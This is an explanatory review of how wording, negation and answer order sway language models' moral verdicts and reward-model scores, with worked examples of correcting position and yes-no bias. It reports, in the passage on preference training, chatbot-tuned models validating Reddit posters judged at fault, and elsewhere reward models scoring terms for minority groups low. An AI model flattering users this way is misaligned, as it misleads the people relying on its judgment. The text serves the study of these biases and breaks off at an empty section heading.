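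### Wording in Moral Machine dilemmas

Moral Machine dilemmas ask which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave four open-weight models 50,000 of these dilemmas in 16 formats. Some formats changed the order or the tags, and others slightly changed the wording or punctuation.

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, changed 11% of its answers when "Respond with one word only" became a question. It changed 14% when "better for autonomous driving" became "better for you", and 20% when the tags changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama-3-8B changed 30%, 36% and 36% of its answers for the same three changes.

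Some of the variation in these rates, including the 11%, may be random, and Oh and Demberg don't report how often the models' answers change when the same prompt is repeated. "Better for you" is also a doubtful paraphrase, since it could refer to the reader's own interests rather than the right policy for cars.

Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats in only 12.6% of dilemmas. This sounds worse than it is, because each dilemma has 15 chances to flip. If each change independently flipped 11% of answers, only $0.89^{15} \approx 17\%$ of dilemmas would keep the same answer in every format. Flips probably cluster in the same dilemmas, which would raise that figure, while the larger effects of tags and order lower it.

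Oh and Demberg also tested choices between killing people and sparing them, and Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats 64.5% of the time. With the "Case 1" and "Case 2" tags, it chose to spare people more than 99% of the time on average, so it could follow the instructions. Its instability in the dilemmas was due more to their difficulty than to a failure to follow instructions.

The study also shows how a bias toward a tag can look like a moral value. In an earlier experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto, Case 1 spared the larger group in about 75% of the dilemmas that pitted a larger group against a smaller one, and it spared the pets in about 75% of those that pitted pets against humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor saving more lives and to value pets above humans. When Oh and Demberg changed the tags to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama-2-7B nearly always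 chose B, and its apparent values almost entirely reversed. A reward model trained on either set of answers would learn moral preferences that Llama-2-7B didn't have.

### From verdicts to reward scores

A reward model trained on labels that favor the narrator can learn to favor the narrator too. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward answers that protect a user's self-image, such as answers that validate the user's feelings.

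Preference labels may not be the main cause, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks these behaviors through the training of open models. Before training on example answers, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, gave emotional validation to 4.7% of posters whom Reddit had judged to be at fault. That rose to 62.0% after the training, and preference training then lowered it to 52.1%. These figures cover one small model and don't measure contradictory verdicts, but they suggest that correcting the preference labels alone may leave much of the problem in place.

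Testing a reward model directly requires comparing its scores for two fixed answers. For the nurse's case, let $w$ and $w'$ be equivalent wordings, and let A and B be answers that recommend reporting the error and speaking privately. The model keeps the same preference if

$$r(w,A)-r(w,B) \quad\text{and}\quad r(w',A)-r(w',B)$$

have the same sign. It keeps the same strength of preference only if the two gaps are equal.

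### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. The models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including code fragments and emoji.

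Even models from the same developer ranked words differently. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while another put "freedom" ahead of "love". The second model also gave some of its lowest scores to "homosexuals" and to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups score low because they often appear in the unsafe or rejected answers used in training.

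When the prompt asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest", scores stayed very similar in all ten models. The two wordings are close paraphrases, so the result is consistent with framing invariance, at least for this pair of words.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative each word was, this held in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Replacing a word with a rarer synonym could therefore change an answer's reward, even if the moral content stays the same.

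### Best and worst are not mirror images

Asking for the "worst" thing raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but only partly reversed the ranking from the "best" prompt. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

A reward model's token rankings for a question and its negation can fail to mirror each other without violating negation invariance, because the score measures how good a token is as an answer, not how good the thing it names is. For example, a code fragment is a bad answer to both questions, and "depends" can be a reasonable answer to both. The ranking should reverse only among answers that name something and take a clear position.

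More worryingly, the size of the score gaps depended on the question. With "best", nine of the ten models had larger score gaps among positive words than among negative ones, while with "worst", five showed the reverse. Christian and colleagues compare this to people who focus on good points when choosing a vacation and on bad points when canceling one. That comparison is shaky because attempts to replicate Shafir's experiments have had mixed results.

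They also suggest that asking labelers only which answer is better may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. This would matter for safety, because training must steer a model away from a dangerous answer even when the alternative is also poor. But their experiment changed the question shown to the reward model, not the one labelers answered. Testing this would require training one reward model on "better" labels and another on "worse" labels for the same pairs of answers.

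### Reward scores as measures of value

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings of about 7,500 things, people and concepts with people's votes on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation for which, ignoring ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The average $\tau$ between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

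The reward models and visitors agreed less at the bottom of the human ranking than at the top. Visitors ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models placed it much higher. The models also placed "Black people" far lower than visitors did, at an average rank of about 6,600 compared with about 200.

The human ranking is an imperfect standard because the site's visitors aren't a representative sample, they see pictures, and "rank higher" doesn't necessarily mean "morally better". But the reward models disagree with each other regardless of the human ranking, so a developer who replaced one highly rated reward model with another could end up rewarding different values.

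None of these prompts describes a moral case, and a one-word answer gives a reward model little to judge. The results are therefore better evidence about what can influence a score than about how often rewording a dilemma would change which answer scores higher. Measuring how often that happens requires full answers and the same comparison of gaps as in the nurse's case. This is close to the ranking test that *reWordBench* applies to reworded inputs.

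## How model verdicts respond to the negated question

Language models often contradict themselves when someone reverses a moral question, and in the one large comparison they contradicted themselves much more often than people did. Most of the evidence comes from questions about a single act, such as whether someone should rob a store, so it is only indirect evidence about labels that mark which of two options is better or worse.

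### A pull toward "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people. Dolan (2025) describes the paper's four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The second tested logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas on 474 new participants. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole.

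In one example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. The models tended to answer "no" to both, which means leaving the call in the second version but not the first. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average difference between "yes" and "no" on the Reddit cases was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

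Some of the models' "no" answers may be consistent, because someone who finds both choices acceptable can answer "no" to both forms of the question. 404 Media gives the general forms of the Reddit questions as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" But the same is true of the people in the study, who showed a much smaller gap, so this explains the models' bias only if the models rate many more choices as acceptable than people do.

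The models also preferred inaction. They chose to help others 99.25% of the time when helping meant carrying on as before, but only about half the time when it required a change of course, such as leaving a job. People chose to help about half the time in both cases. Unlike the pull toward "no", this omission bias doesn't violate negation invariance and can be defended morally, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

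A single question can't separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model would otherwise split evenly on the roommate case, but inaction gets a bonus of 20 percentage points and the answer "no" gets a bonus of 10. Asked whether to leave the meeting, it chooses to stay $50+20+10=80\%$ of the time. Asked whether to stay, it chooses to stay $50+20-10=60\%$ of the time. The 20-point gap is twice the "no" bonus, because the inaction bonus is the same in both cases and cancels.

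*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a similar bias toward answering "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. In surveys, people tend instead to agree with statements regardless of what they believe.

### Where the bias comes from

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 in their fourth study. Dolan reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments.

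This suggests that chatbot training introduced the bias, and that fine-tuning doesn't always do so. But the comparison covers only one model family, and chatbot training usually combines example answers with preference training, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the bias.

Preference labels could easily fail to reveal the problem even if they didn't cause it. A labeler who rates one reply at a time may see a sensible, cautious "no" without knowing that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question. Maier, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that people's ratings of responses are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test directly for inconsistent answers.

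### From two statements to one index

Two 2026 audits by Elkins and Chun ask models to agree or disagree with statements instead of answering "yes" or "no". One gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a police officer should plant evidence on someone believed to have committed a horrendous crime. Each model judged four statements about each dilemma, 30 times per statement. The other, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, covers 23 models with the same dilemmas and statements. The audits share many models, and both report significant framing effects in 61.9% of model-dilemma combinations, so neither independently replicates the other.

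To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun convert them to support for the act. Let $p_0$ be how often a model agrees that someone should do it, and $p_1$ how often it agrees that they should not. The two estimates of support are

$$P_0 = p_0, \qquad P_1 = 1-p_1.$$

Their Negation Sensitivity Index, which the 23-model audit calls the Syntactic Variation Index, is the largest estimate minus the smallest:

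$$\mathrm{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f,$$

where $f$ runs over the statements. A score of 0 means that the estimates match, and 1 means that support goes from never to always. For "should" and "should not" alone, the index is $|p_0+p_1-1|$. Because the statements are contraries, some of this gap can come from respondents who think the act is merely permissible.

Noise alone also raises the index, because the index compares the largest and smallest of four estimates, which chance pushes apart. A model that supported an act exactly 50% of the time under all four statements would score about 0.19 on average with 30 runs per statement. Elkins and Chun simulated this effect in the 16-model audit and subtracted it, which lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 0.18 to 0.07. All 16 models still scored higher than noise could plausibly explain.

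### Should he rob the store?

In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. He has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The table gives the percentage of answers that count as support for the robbery.

| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 52% | 40% | 25% |
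| He should not rob the store | 100% | 98% | 41% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 100% | 44% | 20% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 98% | 0% | 50% |

The second row shows disagreement. The small models never agreed that the repairman should not rob the store, and the US models agreed 2% of the time. The index from the first two rows alone is 0.48 for the small models, 0.58 for the US models and 0.16 for the Chinese models. With all four rows, it is 0.48, 0.98 and 0.30, respectively. These figures only illustrate the method, because the published index is calculated for each model and dilemma and then averaged.

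### The results of simple negation

Across all 14 dilemmas, the four small open models, which have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, supported the act 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". Converting the figures back into agreement makes them easier to interpret:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum | Inferred support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
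| Small open (4) | 24% | 23% | 47% | 24%, then 77% |
| US commercial (8) | 25% | 66% | 91% | 25%, then 34% |
| Chinese commercial (4) | 37% | 79% | 116% | 37%, then 21% |

The small models usually rejected both statements. The commercial groups came much closer to 100%, but large opposite errors can cancel out in an average. The US models changed far more on the robbery than their overall figures suggest. The 23-model audit found a similar pattern, with support among its small open models rising from 29% to 80%.

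Models also agreed with each other less under negation. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 73% of the time on "should" and 59% on "should not". Most of that drop would happen even if each model answered at random at its group's average rate. Pairs would then agree about 60% of the time on "should" and 51% on "should not", because the small models have moved to the other side. The remaining 5 or so of the 14 points would then reflect models that came to disagree about particular dilemmas.

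The small open models differ from the commercial ones in size, training and how they were run, so their poor results don't show that open models in general mishandle negation. One commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.71, worse than one of the four small open models. The 23-model audit attributes robustness to "alignment investment", which seems to conflict with the finding that chatbot training introduced a bias in Llama. Both could be true if a developer's early chatbot training creates the bias and later work reduces it, but neither audit measured how much effort went into alignment.

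### Why the longer statements don't isolate negation

In the robbery dilemma, the longer statements negate "save his daughter" rather than "rob the store". A model may reject "he should not save his daughter if he must rob the store" because the statement means leaving the daughter without surgery. The same model may still oppose the robbery and favor finding another way to pay, but the conversion counts its answer as support for robbing the store.

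For the small models, support reached 100% on this type of statement across the 14 dilemmas, compared with 77% for simple negation. The 100% is weaker evidence than the 77% of a problem with "not", because this type of statement changes more than the "not".

The published scores include both longer statements. Each score is the gap between the two most different results out of four, and the average in the 23-model audit was 0.52. Elkins and Chun interpret this average as the effect of replacing "should" with "should not", but the effect of simple negation is probably smaller.

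### Reasoning modes and domains

Some models were steadier in their reasoning versions. The index fell from 0.47 for Grok 4.1's non-reasoning version to 0.20 for its reasoning version. In the 23-model audit, the score for Kimi K2 fell only from 0.39 to 0.32 in its thinking version, which was much steadier on the military dilemmas (0.15, down from 0.58) but less steady on the legal ones (0.40, up from 0.05). The versions may also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not have caused these changes.

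Removing randomness from the answers didn't help. When the models that Elkins and Chun retested for the 23-model audit always gave their most likely answer, their average index rose from 0.67 to 0.80, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Arithmetic alone could explain part of the rise. A model that supports an act 40% of the time under one statement and 60% under another has a gap of 0.20, which becomes 1 if the model always gives its most likely answer.

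Sensitivity also varied by domain. The 16-model audit reports these averages:

| Domain | Average index |
|---|---|
| Financial | 0.65 |
| Military | 0.63 |
| Business | 0.63 |
| Legal | 0.45 |
| Science | 0.38 |
| Education | 0.37 |
| Medical | 0.36 |

Elkins and Chun suggest that medicine's established principles may make the models' verdicts more stable. But each domain has only two dilemmas, and the medical ones differ sharply. In the 23-model audit, verdicts on whether to break a patient's confidentiality to report a planned assault hardly changed. The other medical dilemma asks whether a doctor should give the only dose of a drug to a young father in prison or to the doctor's own elderly uncle. The domain average may therefore reflect how finely balanced the chosen dilemmas are, and Elkins and Chun treat the differences between domains as exploratory.

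### What human coders found

The audits required models to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving a reason. To test whether the forced answers matched the models' reasoning, Elkins and Chun had two trained annotators code 198 responses from the 16-model audit. They could mark each response as supporting the act, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, being uncertain, or refusing to judge.

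The conversion had counted 102 of these responses as support. The coders rejected 39 of them (38%). Of the rejected responses, 25 contained reasoning against the act, eight expressed uncertainty, five contained a refusal to judge and one described the act as permissible. The error rate was highest, at 46%, for the longer negated statement.

In 26 of the 198 responses, or 13%, the decision and the reason contradicted each other. The small open models produced 21 of these in 66 responses, and the other models produced five in 132. In nearly a third of the small models' coded responses, a developer who stored only the decision would record a verdict that the model's explanation contradicted. It isn't obvious whether the decision or the reason is the model's real verdict, but such a response is a poor moral label either way.

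The coding also suggests that much of the small models' jump from 24% to 77% comes from the forced answer rather than a change of moral view. After adjusting for the makeup of the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that models supported the act in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not". These estimates cover all 16 models and are imprecise because they rest on few responses. The sample also deliberately included extra negated statements.

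Using another model as the coder doesn't solve this. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human coders on 81% of responses but never used the categories for responses that didn't take a side. GPT-5-mini sorted everything into support or opposition.

### Ignoring "not" or agreeing with everything

A model that ignores "not" treats "he should not rob the store" as "he should rob the store". If it opposes robbery, it disagrees with both statements, and the conversion counts its disagreement with the negated one as support for robbery. The more strongly such a model opposes robbery, the more it appears to favor it under negation. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked also accepts "should not" too readily, so under negation it appears to oppose the act.

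The sum of the two agreement rates helps distinguish these failures only if the test includes both acts the model opposes and acts it favors. In this invented example, a coherent model supports one act 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. The last two rows show what happens if the model answers automatically in half the runs.

| Behavior | Opposed act: "should", "should not" | Sum | Favored act: "should", "should not" | Sum |
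|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 20%, 80% | 100% | 80%, 20% | 100% |
| Ignores "not" | 20%, 20% | 40% | 80%, 80% | 160% |
| Often agrees automatically | 60%, 90% | 150% | 90%, 60% | 150% |
| Often disagrees automatically | 10%, 40% | 50% | 40%, 10% | 50% |

Ignoring "not" looks much like a habit of disagreeing if the test includes only acts the model opposes, and much like a habit of agreeing if it includes only acts the model favors.

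Elkins and Chun conclude that the small models ignore "not", because they agreed with both statements at similarly low rates (24% and 23%). A habit of disagreeing would fit those averages too, and results on individual dilemmas count against their explanation. In the robbery dilemma, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and with "should not" 0% of the time. If they had all ignored "not", both figures would be 52%. The models that supported the robbery therefore did not ignore "not", though some of the others may have.

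In an even clearer example, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models supported firing 100% of the time under both simple statements. On the audit's scale, this means that they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not. These answers are coherent, whether or not the verdict is right, but Elkins and Chun say that the models ignored the "not".

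Commercial models made the opposite error on the medical dilemmas. Their inferred support fell from 41% to 7%, which means they agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time. These rates sum to 134%, so at least some of the answers contradict each other. If the models had ignored "not", the two rates would have been equal, so a tendency to agree explains this result better.

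A tendency to disagree is also not quite the same as a pull toward the word "no". Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that even the yes-no shift mixes the pull of the answer word, the effect of its printed position and a tendency to stick to one verdict.

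## Estimating the preference apart from order and wording effects

Any single answer to a moral comparison reflects both a preference and the effects of order, wording and question direction. Asking about the same case in balanced versions can separate the preference, called the stance, from these effects, because each reversal changes the direction of one effect and leaves the preference unchanged.

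### Averaging over both orders

The simplest method is to ask in both orders and average the results. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a judge picks option $i$ when $i$ comes first, and $p_{ji}$ the probability that it picks $j$ when $j$ comes first. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives the average as

$$\tilde p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{ij} + (1-p_{ji})\big).$$

In the nurse case, when the question is which option is better, reporting wins 80% of the time if it comes first and 50% if it comes second, an average of 65%. A judge that always picks the first option averages 50%, which favors neither option.

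*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging a judge's preferences over both orders keeps the right winner but understates how strongly the judge prefers it. If position decides most of the answers, a difference in quality can change only the rest. The paper measures strength in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale of the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model. Let $D$ be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good options minus the probability that it picks the second. When the options are close in quality, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about $1-D^2$. A judge that picks the first of two equally good options 90% of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the average keeps only about 36% of the real strength.

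This shrinkage is large for some real judges. On one dataset, Llama-4-Scout was 54% as sensitive to quality with both orders averaged as with an explicit correction for position.

The shrinkage doesn't change the majority label, because the same option still wins. But a reward model trained on the averaged probabilities would learn score gaps that are too small, and the gaps would be smallest for the judges with the strongest position bias.

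### Davidson and Beaver's order term

Davidson and Beaver proposed an alternative in 1977, which adds position to the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, compare it to home advantage in sports. If the options have strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, the probability that $i$ wins when it comes first is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\gamma\pi_i}{\gamma\pi_i+\pi_j},$$

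where $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first. In log-odds, with $s = \log\pi$ and $b = \log\gamma$, this becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j \pm b,$$

with a plus sign when $i$ comes first and a minus sign when it comes second.

Under the "better" question, the log-odds for reporting are 1.386 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The score gap is half the sum of these values, and the position term is half their difference, so both are 0.693. A gap of 0.693 corresponds to a probability of 0.67, slightly above the plain average of 0.65. Here $D$ is one third, so by the shrinkage formula, averaging should reduce the gap from 0.693 to about 0.62, which matches the log-odds of 0.65.

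*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends ranking language models with a model of this kind rather than by average win rates. On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that a model without bias terms ranked claude-v1 first. They also found that adding a position term put GPT-4 first, as human votes did.

A developer doesn't always need to show every pair in both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out which sets of comparisons are enough. Suppose the nurse could also do nothing. The developer could show reporting before speaking privately, speaking privately before doing nothing, and doing nothing before reporting. Adding up the log-odds for the first option in each pair cancels the three score gaps and leaves $3b$, three times the position bias. This takes three comparisons instead of six, but it assumes that one score per option explains the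 judge's preferences. If the judge really preferred the options in a circle, the calculation would mistake that for position bias.

With only two options, there is no such loop, so the developer has to ask in both orders or estimate $b$ from other cases. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* suggests a way to do the latter. If a judge gives the first option an average probability of 0.60 across many pairs, the pull toward the first option is roughly the log-odds of 0.60, or 0.41. The developer can then correct each answer without asking again, provided that the better options don't tend to come first and that the pull is about the same in every case.

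The calculation fails if a judge always gives the same answer. If reporting wins every time it comes first, its log-odds in that order are infinite, and a larger gap always fits the data better. Liu and colleagues keep the estimates finite by adding a penalty on large ones. But no calculation can recover a preference that never affects the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first option in more than 99% of their matched comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity to quality was zero even after the correction.

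### All four versions of the nurse case

The 0.67 estimate is corrected for order but still depends on asking which option is better. To include the answers about which option is worse, we convert them into support for reporting. If the labeler names reporting as worse 70% of the time, support for reporting is 30%.

| Question | First option | Picks reporting | Support for reporting | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
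| Which is better? | Reporting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| Which is better? | Speaking privately | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Which is worse? | Reporting | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.847 |
| Which is worse? | Speaking privately | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.405 |

Four numbers allow four estimates. For each one, we add the log-odds with the signs in its row and divide by 4:

| Effect | Better, reporting first | Better, reporting second | Worse, reporting first | Worse, reporting second | Estimate |
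|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | + | + | + | + | 0.236 |
| Pull to the first option | + | − | − | + | 0.660 |
| Better/worse effect | + | + | − | − | 0.457 |
| Remainder | + | − | + | − | 0.034 |

The signs for the pull toward the first option switch when the question asks which option is worse, because choosing an option then counts against it. If reporting comes first, the labeler names it as worse more often, which lowers its support.

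The stance of 0.236 corresponds to a probability of 0.56, so the labeler only slightly favors reporting. The original 0.80 came mostly from the form of the question. Position contributes 0.660 of the 1.386 log-odds, or almost half, the better/worse effect about a third, and the stance about a sixth. Removing the position effect lowers 0.80 to 0.67, and removing the better/worse effect as well lowers it to 0.57.

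The better/worse effect means that the labeler tends to name reporting whether it is asked which option is better or which is worse. People did something similar in Shafir's custody problem. In the numerical example of his theory, averaging cancels the opposite errors in choosing and rejecting. But a developer who averages is treating the two questions as equally good measures. One who thinks that "which is better?" is the right moral question, and that "which is worse?" distorts it, would keep the estimate of 0.67.

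The remainder measures whether the option of reporting gains from being listed first under both questions, beyond the other effects. It is close to zero here, so a simpler model with only a stance, a position pull and a better/worse effect would fit almost as well.

### How many answers and versions it takes

These estimates treat the four probabilities as known. With $n$ independent answers to each version, each estimate has a standard error of about $1.1/\sqrt{n}$. At 30 answers per version, the standard error is 0.20, which is small enough to detect the position pull but too large to tell whether the labeler favors reporting at all. Detecting a stance of 0.236 would take about 83 answers per version, or more than 330 in total. People would remember their earlier answers, so a developer could give each version to a different random group and estimate one stance for all the groups together.

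Four versions can't separate every bias. If reporting always has the tag A, a pull toward the letter A can't be distinguished from the better/worse effect, because both make the labeler name reporting under either question. If the first line always has the tag A, the pull toward the letter becomes part of the position estimate. Separating these effects requires swapping the tags too, which makes eight versions. The total number of answers need not double, because each estimate uses the answers to all the versions.

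Wording is harder to balance than order, though some wordings come in natural pairs, such as lives saved and lives lost. In the original disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option when it was described in lives saved, and 22% when it was described in lives lost. The midpoint of these results in log-odds is −0.16, or 46%. This summarizes the two groups fairly, but it may not match the view anyone would hold after seeing both wordings.

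Most paraphrases have no opposite. A developer can average over several of them, but the result depends on which ones they wrote. If three of four descriptions of the nurse case stress patient safety, averaging won't remove the slant. The spread between wordings is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### Huang's yes-no experiment

The largest application of this approach to moral questions is an attempt to separate three possible sources of the pull toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found: the word itself, its position as the last answer, and a tendency to reject what the question proposes. The July 2026 version, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026), concluded that the frontier models tested had almost no bias toward rejection itself. A later version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers more models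 and finds that some do have a bias in the verdict itself, but toward "yes".

The later version uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with Cheung and colleagues' original text. It tests ten frontier models in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the models reason before answering, for a total of 1.35 million trials.

The basic test asks "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same act. Let $p_a$ be the share of "yes" answers to the first question and $p_o$ the share of "no" answers to the second. Both measure support for the act. Their sum gives the stance and their difference gives the bias:

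$$z = p_a + p_o - 1, \qquad b = p_a - p_o.$$

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A model that always answers "no" has $p_a = 0$ and $p_o = 1$, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1.

To separate the word from its position, Huang also asks for "no or yes". If $b_{yn}$ is the bias with "yes" first and $b_{ny}$ the bias with "no" first, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{yn}+b_{ny}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{yn}-b_{ny}).$$

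The two parts add up to $b_{yn}$, which Huang calls the apparent bias because it is the bias one would measure using the usual order.

The word part still combines a preference for the word "no" with a preference for the negative verdict. A neutral-label test separates the two by having the model answer, for example, "A" for yes or "B" for no, then swapping the letters' meanings. Combining both questions, both meanings and both orders makes eight versions. A consistent model should give the affirmative answer in four of them, because supporting the act means affirming one question and denying the other. Any affirmative answers beyond four indicate a preference for the affirmative verdict.

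### Two models with opposite problems

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both with reasoning off, show why the last step matters. Negative numbers mean a tendency to answer "no" or, for position, to choose the last answer.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| From the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| From position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |
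| Verdict attachment, 1 and 2 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Verdict attachment, + and − | +0.07 | +0.39 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. A neutral respondent could also answer "no" to both questions, but should then also pick the letter that meant "no". Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no such tendency, so the bias seems to come almost entirely from the surface form of the question. The letter test is weak evidence because it had usable data for only 11 dilemmas, but the numeral test covered 18 and also gave a bias much smaller in magnitude than −0.70.

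GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in the ordinary yes-no test. When it answered with letters instead, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, so its rates of approving and opposing the same acts add up to about 142%. Neutrality can't explain a total above 100%. Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree, including Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26) and GPT-5.4 mini (+0.22), both answering with letters and with reasoning off.

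It's unclear why this doesn't appear in Luna's yes-no answers. A pull toward the word "no" could be canceling the pull toward affirming. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and swapped their meanings, Luna had almost no pull toward either word (0.02). The letter format may produce some of the affirmative answers.

The result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang reran the test with pairs of questions about opposite actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while the word part showed a bias of −0.29 toward "no". The +0.42 is therefore evidence about how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", and subtracting it from the model's answers to other moral questions would be a mistake.

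Reasoning before answering helped both models, but the ordinary test would show this only for Sonnet 4.5, whose apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning level, while its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

### Ratings and free-text answers

Huang also measured the stance without yes-no answers. Models rated how acceptable an act and its alternative were. The questions used two scales and three wordings, and the high end of the scale meant acceptable in some versions and unacceptable in others. The stance is the average difference between the two ratings. If a model rated reporting the medication error 7 out of 10 and speaking privately 5 out of 10, its stance would be 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

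Ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these forms, depending on the configuration. By comparison, each configuration's stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points. Sonnet 4.5 was among the steadier models, at 0.14, even though it answered "no" to nearly everything in the yes-no test. Repeating one form would have missed most of the variation, because in the median configuration about 90% of the variance between forms came from the forms themselves and 10% from noise.

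In a third test, models gave free-form answers about what they would do. Two other models classified the answers, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They never assigned opposite choices to the same response. Across dilemmas, the choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the stances from the balanced yes-no questions.

This is good evidence that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but weaker evidence that they agree on the verdict in each one. The correlation would be the same even if free-text answers favored action more than the other method did, by a fixed amount in every dilemma. What a model says it would do can also differ from what it rates as most acceptable.

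### Why a correction doesn't transfer well between cases

Any pull changes close verdicts most, so a small average bias may mean only that the test contained few close cases. Gemini 3 Flash had an average bias near zero, but only three dilemmas were near an even split. In Huang's fitted model, it has a pull of about 1.2 in log-odds toward the word "no". On an evenly split case, that would put its support at 23% when "yes" means support and 77% when "no" does.

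Huang tested whether such estimates could predict bias on new cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the fit to the original dilemmas predicted an average word bias of −0.44 on ten new ones, where the observed average was −0.49, and an average position bias of −0.37, where the observed average was −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word bias and 0.39 for position bias.

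The small number of dilemmas limits all these results. Some models refused to answer two of the 20, so each contrast uses at most 18, however many times Huang repeated the questions. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The figures can also go out of date. Between June and August, one measure of order bias in Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, although the model's identifier stayed the same.

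Average corrections may therefore be good enough for comparing models on a fixed set of cases. To estimate the stance on one case, a developer still has to ask about it in every version before deciding what label, if any, to record.

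## Repairing contradictory labels with logical constraints

When the answers to different versions of a case conflict, a developer has to decide what to record. In constraint-based relabeling, the developer uses logical rules to decide, such as "A and B can't each be better than the other". The developer changes, merges or drops labels until the whole set obeys the rules, before training a model. Other methods penalize inconsistency during training instead. Removing the contradictions is fairly easy, but knowing whether the remaining labels are right is much harder.

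### Drop, flip, merge or soften

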